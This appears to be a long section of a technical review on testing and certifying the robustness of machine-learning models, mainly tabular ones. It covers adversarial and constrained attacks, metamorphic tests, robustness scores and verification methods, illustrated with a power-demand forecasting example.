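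Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013 and drew wide attention to the subject. For every image network and every picture they tried, they found a barely visible change that led to a wrong answer. On handwritten digits, deliberately chosen changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about 16 times as large, left accuracy at 51 percent.

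The same altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit images. After enlarging the changes that fooled one network to 0.1 per pixel, they found that the other misclassified 43 percent of the altered images, compared with 2.7 percent of images with random noise of the same size. An attacker may therefore not need access to the model.

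Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that small changes to an input can change a network's prediction because networks consist of nearly linear units, in which many small changes add up as they do in a weighted sum. Many researchers had at first attributed the problem to the complexity of deep networks. A plain linear classifier of 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent. Moving every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most harmed the prediction raised the error rate to 99 percent, though people could still read the digits.

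The argument holds exactly for that classifier but is less certain for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version and found that their output bends more there than in a random direction, so it is not linear where the explanation requires it to be. Fawzi and colleagues assume only that the boundary between classes is nearly flat, a weaker assumption that is consistent with their measurements. The √d gap therefore has better support than the claim that linearity causes adversarial examples.

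The problem remains after more than a decade of work. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, describes even robustness to small, precisely bounded changes as largely unsolved.

### What counts as a small change in a table

A "small" change to a photograph can mean one that people can't see. Tables have no such standard, because their columns have different units and readers judge a record by whether it is plausible. Researchers usually put the columns on a common scale before measuring a change, which can make a large change sound small. For example, half a standard deviation of the company's temperatures is 4 °C, the same amount by which the forged reading was raised, from 22 to 26 °C.

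Some features can't change gradually. A weekend flag is either 0 or 1, so a change of 0.1 has no meaning. Other features depend on one another. If the model takes the day's minimum, mean and maximum temperature, an attacker who raises only the mean may push it above the maximum and reveal the forgery. An attacker can't alter some features at all. Someone with a lamp can warm the thermometer but can't change the date or yesterday's demand, which the company's own meters recorded.

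In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) applied limits of this kind to models that detect attacks in network traffic. An attacker controls what to send and when, but not how the victim's computer replies, so Zaro allowed changes to 42 of the 82 features. Whole numbers had to stay whole, and every minimum, mean and maximum had to stay in order. The largest change Zaro considered realistic, 0.2 on a standardised logarithmic scale, roughly doubles a typical feature.

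Under these limits, a random forest and XGBoost still detected 99.7 percent of the altered attacks, even when the search tried values on both sides of the trees' thresholds. The weaker of two neural networks detected 90.9 percent. The ban on changing half of the features probably explains only part of these detection rates, because by the √(d/m) formula it would make a linear model only about 1.4 times harder to fool. All the detectors found at least 99.9 percent of unaltered attacks, so most attacks presumably lay far from the boundary before they were altered.

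The same detectors did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data, the random forest detected 76.2 percent of that family on average, XGBoost 40.2 percent, and the two neural networks about a quarter. Stability under small changes to known attacks did not reliably predict performance on new ones.

Nassiri and colleagues, who used similar data in their poisoning experiments, also tested evasion. They let every feature change, even if the result could not occur in real traffic, and compared deliberately chosen changes with random noise within the same limits. On one dataset, with changes of up to half a standard deviation per feature, chosen changes altered 64.7 percent of XGBoost's predictions and noise altered 26.1 percent. The largest difference between the two was 54 percentage points, for TabPFN-2.5. For TabICL on the other dataset,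 noise at the largest size altered almost as many predictions as chosen changes did, so its high failure rate there was mostly due to a general sensitivity to changes of that size.

XGBoost looks far less stable in these tests than in Zaro's, although both partly used versions of the same dataset. The missing limits are one likely reason. But Nassiri and colleagues also trained on only 2,000 rows and removed the seven most revealing features, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the limits alone.

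### Attacks on tabular foundation models

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that obeyed the rules of each dataset and still caused large drops in accuracy. The datasets cover loans (28 features and 9 rules linking them), phishing and legitimate web addresses (63 features, 14 rules), and the survival of intensive-care patients (186 features, 31 rules). The attacker knows the model and its context rows but can change only the row awaiting a prediction. The table gives the percentage of rows in the class of interest that each model classified correctly, before and after the strongest attack.

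| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (a neural network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are more vulnerable than the best specialised ones, and the comparison with STG supports this. The foundation models did about as badly as XGBoost, which many companies use. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* suggests something similar for other kinds of altered data. In eight tests, TabPFN's average score stayed 0.014 to 0.046 above XGBoost's, compared with a lead of 0.026 on clean data. However, Djilani and colleagues ran each foundation model as a single copy,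 whereas these models average several copies by default. They found that this made no significant difference, but checked only on clean data.

Rows altered to fool one model can also fool others. Loan records altered against TabPFN v2 lowered the random forest's score from 64.6 to 30.8 percent and XGBoost's from 67.9 to 32.7 percent. The effect was weaker on web addresses, where the random forest scored 82.2 percent and XGBoost 53.1 percent. A tabular foundation model is convenient for this kind of attack because the attacker needs only some labelled rows to use one.

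These transfers also reveal a weakness in the main results. Loan records altered to fool VIME, another neural network, reduced the random forest's accuracy to 6.5 percent, compared with 27.5 percent under the attack aimed directly at it. The direct attack had missed many damaging changes. Its figures measure accuracy under one particular search, and the true worst case can be much lower. The random forest's apparent advantage on loans may come entirely from having no gradient for the attack to follow.

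How much an attacker needs to know depends on the data. When the attacker had only a tenth of the context rows to build a copy of TabPFN v2, the attack on the loan data left accuracy at 46.0 percent, compared with 9.2 percent without that limit. On the intensive-care data, the same limit raised accuracy under attack only from 30.8 to 36.9 percent.

Djilani and colleagues also propose a defence that does not change the network's weights. It replaces context rows with adversarially altered versions that keep their correct labels, so the context contains examples of the changes the model will face. This raised TabPFN v2's accuracy under attack from 9.0 to 41.2 percent on the loan data, from 25.2 to 69.4 percent on the web address data and from 30.8 to 51.5 percent on the intensive care data. Accuracy on unaltered rows of the class of interest changed by less than one percentage point. Retraining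 the weights on altered rows, the usual defence, achieved only 12.0, 31.2 and 31.1 percent under attack.

The gain depends on which attack produced the new context. When the rows came from a weaker attack, TabPFN v2 reached only 14.7 percent on loans against the stronger attack. This suggests that a context built with today's strongest attack could also fail against a future, stronger attack.

### Changes that should not matter

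Some changes reorder the table without altering any value in it. Swapping two columns in both the training data and the new row adds no information about demand, and a least-squares line gives the same forecast afterwards. The distance between the two versions of the input is effectively zero, so if a model's prediction changes, no Lipschitz constant can bound that change.

In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) tested small input changes on general language models, which some people now use to predict numbers directly from examples in a prompt. They generated artificial data from a linear rule with ten variables, then renamed the variables, reordered the columns or rows, switched the text format, or rounded numbers from 15 digits to 10. They measured the percentage by which the average prediction error changed, in either direction.

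| Model | Labelled examples | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, examples in the prompt | 10 to 500 | up to 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 4,000 | up to 24% |
| Llama-3-8B, examples in the prompt | 10 or 20 | 0.6 to 9.8% |
| TabPFN | 10 to 4,000 | 0.20 to 3.04% |
| Random forest | 4,000 | 0.01 to 0.15% |
| Small neural network | 4,000 | 0.01% or less |

The 82 percent came from changing names such as "X0" and "X1" to "First_Variable" and "Second_Variable", with ten examples in the prompt. When GPT-4o-mini was told that the examples were in no particular order, the effect of reversing them fell from 69 to 44 percent with ten examples but rose from 2 to 6 percent with 500. Liu and colleagues found that, inside Llama-3-8B, the first and last examples received more weight than those in the middle, which may explain part of the effect. Both language models date from 2024,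 so the figures may not apply to current ones.

The random forest's predictions changed no more than they did when it was retrained with a different random seed. TabPFN returns identical predictions when it runs twice on the same table, so the changes in its predictions must come from the changes to the table. Liu and colleagues compare TabPFN to a calculator whose sum depends on the order of the numbers, and consider even a small effect disqualifying.

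That verdict looks harsh given the absolute errors. TabPFN's 3.04 percent comes from tests with 20 examples, while the random forest had 4,000. With 4,000 examples, reordering columns changed TabPFN's average error by 0.75 percent, but that error was only 0.088, compared with 0.485 for the forest. In absolute terms, the largest change in average error was about 0.0007 for both models. Larger changes in individual predictions could still cancel out in the average, and the study doesn't report those for TabPFN. A company that uses such a model can avoid the effect by keeping the columns in one fixed order.

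## How is stability tested?

A stability test involves four choices: what to change, by how much, which output to compare, and how large a difference counts as failure. These correspond to Freiesleben and Grote's modifier, domain, target and tolerance. For example, whether a 3 percent change in TabPFN's average error counts as a fault depends on the tolerance the tester set beforehand.

Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the procedure of Confiance.ai, a French industrial research programme. The engineer first states the largest acceptable change in the model's behaviour at a given strength of perturbation, then perturbs the test data and compares the results with those from the unperturbed data. If the change is slightly too large, the engineer can weaken the perturbation until the model passes. With a tolerance of 15 MW, the demand line fails at a temperature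 error of 2 °C, which shifts the forecast by 20 MW, and passes at 1.5 °C. Someone must then compare the 1.5 °C with the thermometer's actual errors, because even a poor model will usually pass if the perturbation is weak enough.

A test plan for the power company could look like this:

| Test | Change | Comparison | Failure if | Result for the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Every reading from −20 to 60 °C | Forecast against the lowest demand engineers think possible | Below 700 MW | Fails below −10 °C |
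| Noise | Random errors of up to 1 °C on 1,000 past days | Forecast before and after | Over 15 MW | Passes, 10 MW at most |
| Typing error | 22 entered as 220 | Forecast before and after | Over 15 MW | Fails, 1,980 MW |
| Frozen thermometer | Yesterday's 22 °C repeated on a 31 °C day | Forecast before and after | Over 50 MW | Fails, 90 MW |
| Replayed heatwave | A past 41 °C day with demand of 1,290 MW | Forecast against actual demand | Over 50 MW | Fails, 80 MW too low |
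| Units | 71.6 °F sent through the unit converter instead of 22 °C | The two forecasts | Over 1 MW | Passes |
| Worst case | Any reading within 4 °C of the true one | Forecast before and after | Over 15 MW | Fails, 40 MW |

### The main designs

A sweep varies one feature across its training range and beyond while the others stay fixed. It would show where a decision tree's predictions level off or where a ReLU network's continue along a steep slope. The step size matters because a sweep in whole degrees would miss the quirk at 22.3 °C. A sweep also misses faults that appear only when two features have unusual values at once, such as extreme heat on a public holiday.

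Noise tests change many records at random, usually at several strengths. The test suite in *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds noise in proportion to each column's standard deviation, deletes values, multiplies some columns by a drift factor and replaces categories with "unknown". In *Using elementary disturbances for testing of machine learning models*, Hast and Lindevall (2020) increased simple disturbances to images and sound recordings until the model's output changed. They concluded that these breaking points help predict how a model will handle unseen disturbances, such as fish-eye distortion.

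Tests of failed sensors should include both missing readings and readings stuck at one value. Software may detect a missing reading, but a stuck thermometer keeps sending a plausible temperature. The resulting forecast error may be small on the first day, so the test has to last long enough for the weather to change.

When testers replay a historical extreme, the forecast should change, unlike in the other designs. They therefore compare it with what actually happened, although such forecasts are difficult to score. The replayed day must not be in the training data. For example, if a company forecasting demand has no records above 35 °C, it can refit the model on days up to 30 °C and forecast the hotter ones. This tests extrapolation over five degrees, but can't show what demand would be at 41 °C.

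A worst-case search looks for the most damaging change to an input within a set limit, either by following the model's gradient or by trying inputs and observing the outputs. Any failure it finds is real, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one, and only a certificate can rule that out.

### Relations that must hold

Nobody knows what demand would have been at 26 °C on a day that was really 22 °C. Software engineers call this lack of a known right answer the oracle problem. *Metamorphic testing*, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Chen, gets around it by checking a relation between several outputs. For the demand model, two such relations are

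forecast(22 °C) = forecast(71.6 °F), with the unit converter included, and

forecast(t + 1) ≥ forecast(t) for every t above 25 °C.

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) applied the method to three models that predict heart disease. The data describe 303 patients, 61 of them reserved for testing. All three models ranked patients well, scoring 0.849 to 0.900 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tests required the predicted probability of disease to fall by no more than 0.01 when a risk factor rose, and to change by less than 0.05 when the patient's recorded sex changed. The table gives the share of test patients for whom each model broke these limits.

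| Change to the record | Logistic regression | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 5 years higher | 0% | 32.8% | 39.3% |
| Resting blood pressure, 15 mmHg higher | 67.2% | 31.1% | 49.2% |
| Cholesterol, 30 mg/dl higher | 80.3% | 45.9% | 29.5% |
| ST depression (a warning sign on a heart trace), 1 unit higher | 86.9% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Sex swapped | 86.9% | 63.9% | 27.9% |

A broken relation is evidence of a fault in the model only if the relation is correct. Sex is a risk factor for heart disease, so a good model might well break the last of the five relations. Clinicians had not yet reviewed any of them.

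The ST depression result is harder to justify, and the data may be the cause. The original records show disease in 139 of the 303 patients, or 46 percent, but Wu and colleagues report 54.5 percent. A copy of the data with the two labels reversed would give about 54 percent, and a model trained on it would learn that risk falls as ST depression rises. If that is what happened, the metamorphic test detected a fault that the ranking score could not, because reversing the labels in both the training and test data leaves that score unchanged.

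### Measures

For a classifier, *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered records it gets right, and *perturbed* or *robust accuracy* is the share it gets right after the records are altered. Suppose the company's reserve-plant classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 days, and an attack on those 900 turns 300 of them into errors. Clean accuracy is 90 percent, perturbed accuracy is 60 percent, and the *attack success rate* is 300 out of 900, or 33 percent. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, note that the success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100 percent only when the tester attacks just the records the model originally got right. Measured on the 900 days alone, they would be 33 and 67 percent. Published figures that use different denominators are not comparable.

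Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that divides accuracy on perturbed inputs by accuracy on clean inputs, which gives 0.67 in this example. A classifier that guesses at random would score about 1.

The *share of predictions changed* can be measured without knowing the correct answers. It also captures changes that accuracy can miss. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and noise then turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 90 percent although 10 percent of the predictions have changed.

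Testing at one perturbation strength gives only one point on the curve of prediction change against strength. For the demand line, random errors distributed uniformly between −s and +s degrees change the forecast by 5 × s MW on average and 10 × s MW at most, so the average and maximum curves are both straight. Most models' curves bend, and two models' curves can cross, so which model is more stable can depend on the strength tested.

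The horizontal axis can also be misread. *TabICLv2* (2026) reports a curve for six two-class datasets in which random labels replaced between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels. TabICLv2 tended to lose less performance than tree-based methods. If the random labels were coin flips, about half of them were correct by chance, so replacing 50 percent of the labels made only about 25 percent of them wrong.

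### What random trials can show

Suppose 3,000 random trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million trials.

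The trials must be independent. Testing a model on 100 noisy copies of each of 30 days gives 3,000 trials of the noise but only 30 trials of the weather.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that produced the trials. For the reserve-plant classifier with 100 weather readings, 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss the damaging changes that someone who knows the weights can produce on the first attempt.

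Inspecting the model sometimes gives a stronger guarantee than any number of trials. Logistic regression satisfied the age relation for all 61 heart patients, which by itself only limits the failure rate to about 5 percent. But its coefficient for age is positive, so the relation holds for every possible patient.

### AURORA

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presented AURORA, an open-source tool that attacks a classifier in several ways and summarizes the results as a score from 0 to 100.

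AURORA includes five perturbation methods. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump search for altered records near the boundary between two classes. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) estimates the model's gradient from small trial changes. A2PM, designed for tables, alters each feature following a pattern set for that feature. These four need only the model's outputs, while the fifth, Carlini & Wagner, needs its actual gradient. Each method can target any wrong prediction or a specific one. The tool can also enforce simple rules by rounding whole-number features and ensuring that each record has exactly one value per categorical feature.

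Its main novelty is a discount for implausible records. AURORA measures how far each altered record lies from the original, counting 2 for each changed category and adding the scaled distance between the numerical values. The plausibility threshold is

T = 2 × (number of categorical features) + (sum of the absolute medians of the numerical features).

Let x be the distance beyond T. A record within the threshold counts in full. Its weight then falls in a straight line, 1 − 0.9x/T, to one tenth at x = T, and beyond that it is T / (20 × (x − T/2)). Records with impossible categories receive an extra distance penalty once they are past the threshold. The final score is

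100 − (discounted attack success rate + discounted share of predictions changed + relative loss of accuracy) / 3.

Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions from four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the connection state. The model classified 99.3 percent of 1,000 unaltered records correctly. They left out the Carlini & Wagner attack because it needs gradients, which CatBoost, a tree model, does not provide. The table shows attacks meant to cause any wrong answer.

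| Method | Rules enforced | Accuracy after attack | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | Yes | 11.3% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| HopSkipJump | Yes | 57.3% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Boundary Attack | Yes | 90.1% | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| ZOO | Yes | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | No | 18.8% | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| Boundary Attack | No | 31.2% | 68.8% | 0.1% |

The 10.2 must be an error, because a discount cannot raise a figure. A2PM was also by far the fastest, taking 0.17 seconds, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. When A2PM was used to make malicious traffic pass as harmless, it succeeded with 84.5 percent of the records.

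When the attacks had to follow the rules, the model's average score across the methods was 65, rated "robust", but its score was 13, rated "not robust", when only the most effective method for each aim was counted. With unconstrained attacks, the corresponding scores were 83 and 73. Silva and colleagues use these higher scores to warn that a user who tests with unsuitable methods may mistake a weak model for a robust one.

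The ZOO attack never changed a prediction, probably because its tiny trial changes don't affect a tree's output, but it still counts in the average score. Leaving it out would lower the average from 65 to about 54, so including an attack that doesn't work makes the model look safer. The discount for implausible records also doesn't apply to the loss of accuracy, which accounts for almost all of the 27 points lost in the unconstrained worst case. If every altered record were so implausible that the discount removed it, a model that got all of them wrong would still score 67, which AURORA labels "robust".

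The threshold is also a crude guide to plausibility. With two categorical features it is about 4, so an attack can change both the protocol and the connection state without penalty, even if the new values never occur together in real traffic. This may partly explain the contrast with Zaro's intrusion detectors, which caught nearly all altered attacks when the attacker had to keep related features consistent.

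### TabularBench

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. Djilani and colleagues later used three of them (loans, web addresses and intensive-care records); the other two cover botnet traffic and malware. The benchmark uses one strong attack that combines gradients with a search, and the altered records must follow each dataset's rules. If a record breaks a rule, TabularBench restores the original and counts it as correctly classified, instead of applying a sliding discount as AURORA does.

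On the loan data, five kinds of network had clean accuracy between 66 and 70 percent, but this did not predict their stability. Under attack, four of them fell below 8 percent, while the fifth, STG, kept 53.6 percent. Training on altered records raised the accuracy under attack of one of the four, TabTransformer, from 7.9 to 70.3 percent. For networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues also found no relation between resistance to attacks that ignore the rules and resistance to attacks that obey them.

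TabularBench attacks only the class that an adversary would want to disguise, such as phishing addresses, so its scores can make a model look more robust than it is. After training on altered records, a network called TabNet kept 91.8 percent accuracy under attack on web addresses. It flagged 99.4 percent of phishing addresses, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 59 percent of legitimate ones. A filter that flagged every address would score even higher under attack. Testing at a single attack strength is also not enough, because TabNet's accuracy under attack dropped to zero when the permitted change was ten times larger.

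### Should a test include implausible inputs?

Both tools remove or discount unrealistic records, which makes sense when testing deliberate attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that automatic checks or experts can easily catch records that break a table's rules. When run without such rules, the HopSkipJump attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can hold only 0 or 1. A model's response to such a record doesn't show how it would handle an attacker who has to send real network traffic.

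Sensor faults and typing errors, however, can produce implausible values. For the demand model, AURORA's threshold is the median temperature, 20 °C. The change from 22 to 220 is 198 degrees, 178 beyond the threshold, so its weight is 20 / (20 × 178), or 0.6 percent. This weight reduces the 1,980 MW error to 11 MW, less than the 40 MW from the forged 26. The missing-value code −999 would get a weight of 0.1 percent.

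The weight given to a record heatwave may depend on the temperature scale. A rise of 19 degrees, from 22 to 41 °C, is just small enough to keep its full weight. If the temperatures were standardised and had a median of zero, the threshold would also be zero and every change would count as implausible.

For its loan data, TabularBench limits each feature to its range in the training set, so no model is tested on a loan larger than the largest in that set.

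In the heart-disease study, a plausibility filter removed every case from one test. Wu and colleagues simulated a data fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading and retraining the models. A reading of 130 became −130, and the test then added 15, giving −115. The filter accepted only values from 80 to 220, so it excluded all 61 patients. Wu and colleagues treat the missing test cases as a sign of the fault, which works if someone checks the number of cases. Their results table lists a violation rate of 0 percent, and they say only in a footnote that this is not a pass. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) offers a simple remedy, with separate verdicts for "pass", "fail", "skip", "outside the relation's domain", "numerical tolerance issue" and "inconclusive".

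Testers disagree largely because they are concerned with different causes of unusual inputs. Tests against an attacker should include only inputs the attacker could produce. Tests for faults should use faults that actually occur, however absurd the resulting values, and tests for rare events should include events more extreme than any on record. Averaging the three results into one score hides the failures that matter most to the power company.

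The deployed system also has to reject impossible values, so the test should include that step instead of assuming it. TabularBench counts invalid records as correct, which makes sense if a monitor stops them but gives a company without such a monitor too high a score.

### How a good result can mislead

A model can pass a stability test because it was trained on the same kind of perturbation. If the company adds random errors of up to 1 °C to its training data and then tests with the same errors, it learns little from a pass about how the model handles frozen thermometers. The example code for TabularBench fine-tunes a network with the same attack that the benchmark uses for scoring. The score then measures resistance to one attack, and Djilani and colleagues found that a defence built with a weaker attack mostly failed against a stronger one. Testers can guard against this by keeping some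 kinds of perturbation out of training, as they do with test records.

The overlap between test and training data can be less obvious. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), the report on a tabular foundation model, describes a test that varies only the noise in each artificial dataset, across 14 conditions, so differences in error can be attributed to the noise. The model did better than its competitors. But the test tables and all of the model's pretraining tables came from randomly generated systems of cause and effect, and the pretraining tables also had noise added. The model's advantage may not carry over to real tables with different faults.

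Results can also mislead if the test starts after preprocessing. HopSkipJump produced the impossible value 247,739 by directly altering the columns of zeros and ones. A deployed system creates those columns from a category name, and no name produces that number, so the test found failures that could not happen in deployment.

Testing a model without the pipeline that feeds it can miss real errors and overstate others. A tester who enters Celsius values directly into a demand formula will not detect a broken converter that passes on 71.6 instead of 22 for a temperature of 22 °C. If the pipeline clips readings, the tester will also report a far higher forecast for a reading of 220 than the control desk would receive.

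The reversed blood pressures were partly a problem of this kind, because Wu and colleagues raised the pressure after the sign change. If they had raised the true reading before it, logistic regression would have broken the relation for the same 67.2 percent of patients as before the fault. Retraining reverses the sign of the coefficient, so the model's predictions for real patients stay the same.

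## What can be proved about a model's worst case?

A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction cannot change by more than a stated amount within a stated set of inputs. It does not rely on testing, just as the positive age coefficient in the heart-disease model guaranteed a relation for every patient without any trials. For the demand line, the constant slope is enough to prove such a limit.

Like a passed test, a missing certificate is inconclusive, because the method may be too weak to find the proof. *LiST* (2026) relates certificates to attacks on classifiers:

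certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Certified accuracy is the share of test records that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change to the input would change the answer. If the reserve-plant classifier is right on 60 percent of days under an attack, and a verifier can certify 45 percent of days, its true worst-case accuracy is between 45 and 60 percent.

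### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method for neural networks, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. Take the tiny ReLU network

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) − relu(x₁ + x₂).

Start at the input (1, 0) and let each feature move by up to 0.1.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ − x₂, before and after relu | 0.8 | 1.2 |
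| x₁ + x₂, before and after relu | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| y | 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |

The true range is half as wide. Both sums stay positive, so relu changes nothing and y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

The interval bounds are *sound*, because no permitted input can push y outside them, but they are loose. For y to reach 0.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in the first sum and 0.9 in the second. With a tolerance of 0.3, the network would get no certificate even though y stays within the tolerance for every permitted input. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies, and that the excess width grows from layer to layer.

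The same arithmetic can bound the effect of poisoning if it tracks a range for each of the model's weights during training, as in *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025).

### Tighter bounds take longer

A tighter method represents each unit as a formula in x₁ and x₂ instead of two numbers. In the example, x₁ then cancels, and the method finds the exact range. The method is no longer exact when the input to a relu can be either positive or negative.

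That happens if each feature can move by 1 instead of 0.1, which makes both sums run from −1 to 3. The method encloses the bend in relu(z) between two straight lines, 0.75 × (z + 1) above and α × z below, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

| Method | Proved range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −3 to 3 |
| Straight lines, α = 1 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Straight lines, best α (0.75) | −2.25 to 2.25 |
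| Separate cases for each relu | −2 to 2 (exact) |

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks the methods in the same order, with intervals fastest and loosest, and searching for the best α slower but tighter. The method in the last row treats each relu as either on or off, which makes the network linear in each case. Two units give four cases, but 300 could give 2³⁰⁰, so practical tools use *branch and bound*, which splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

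*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) separates two causes of loose bounds: drawing too large a region around a layer's possible values, and replacing ReLU with straight lines. When the features moved by only 0.1, all the looseness came from the oversized region.

An annual competition compares such tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmarks used in the latest one, the largest of which has an image network with 138 million parameters. Some benchmarks use regression networks, including ones that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts and ones that predict power flows on an electricity grid. For the grid networks, the tools must bound how badly a prediction can violate physical limits.

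The report also gives certified accuracy for image classifiers trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains slightly larger ones in 200 classes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the permitted change applies to each value separately.

| Network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
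|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The wider CIFAR-10 network has lower verified robust accuracy at 2/255 than the narrower one, but this may be because the verifier left more of its images undecided. Depending on those undecided images, the true robust accuracy could be from 60.3 to 74.6 percent for the wider network and from 66.0 to 72.6 percent for the narrower one.

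Verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner gave one, and the tool in fourth place gave 94. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers. *TorchLean* (2026) reduces the need to trust the tool by having the proof checker Lean recompute the bounds. Lean accepts a certificate whose bounds are looser than its own, but rejects tighter bounds unless it can prove them.

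### Exact answers for trees

A decision tree has finitely many leaves, so a verifier can list those that a permitted change can reach. In the company's tree, a reading of 32.5 °C that may be off by 1 °C can reach only the leaves for 1,115 and 1,140 MW, so the forecast can change by at most 25 MW. According to *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), the exact calculation for a single tree takes time proportional to the tree's size.

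The worst case is harder to find for an ensemble of trees because a single input has to reach all the chosen leaves. Suppose one tree adds 20 MW above 33 °C and another adds 15 MW below 32 °C. Their combined maximum is 20 MW rather than the sum of 35 MW, because no temperature is both above 33 °C and below 32 °C. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) describes the task as choosing one leaf from each tree so that all their regions overlap. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees, and finding the smallest input change that alters the prediction is NP-complete in general.

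Moderately sized ensembles are still practical to verify. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests. Ensembles can also be designed to make verification easier. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses ensembles in which the best attack splits into separate attacks on the individual trees, so the verifier doesn't have to search through their combinations.

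### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input, adds random bell-shaped noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the central theorem concerns an answer that has probability p, above one half, under noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. The majority answer then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

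R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

The proof uses the worst model consistent with p, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Moving the input a distance r towards this boundary lowers the probability of the leading answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, the probability is still 0.91 at a distance of 0.25 and falls to one half at 0.58.

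For the reserve-plant classifier with 100 standardised weather readings, a radius of 0.58 would cover a change of up to 4.6 °C in one temperature, such as a reading falsified from 22 °C to 26 °C. If all 100 readings are temperatures, the same radius would cover a change of up to 0.46 °C in every reading at once.

The theorem assumes nothing about the model's design, so it could apply to a tabular foundation model with fixed context rows. But it assumes bell-shaped noise and measures changes by straight-line distance, which suits continuous features such as temperature better than binary ones such as a weekend flag. *Position* adds that the radius is the same in every direction, whereas interval methods can reflect that a model is more sensitive to some features than to others. The guarantee also applies to the majority vote, not to the original model.

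Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image, accepting a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. The method abstains when no answer has a clear majority. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the estimate of p stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

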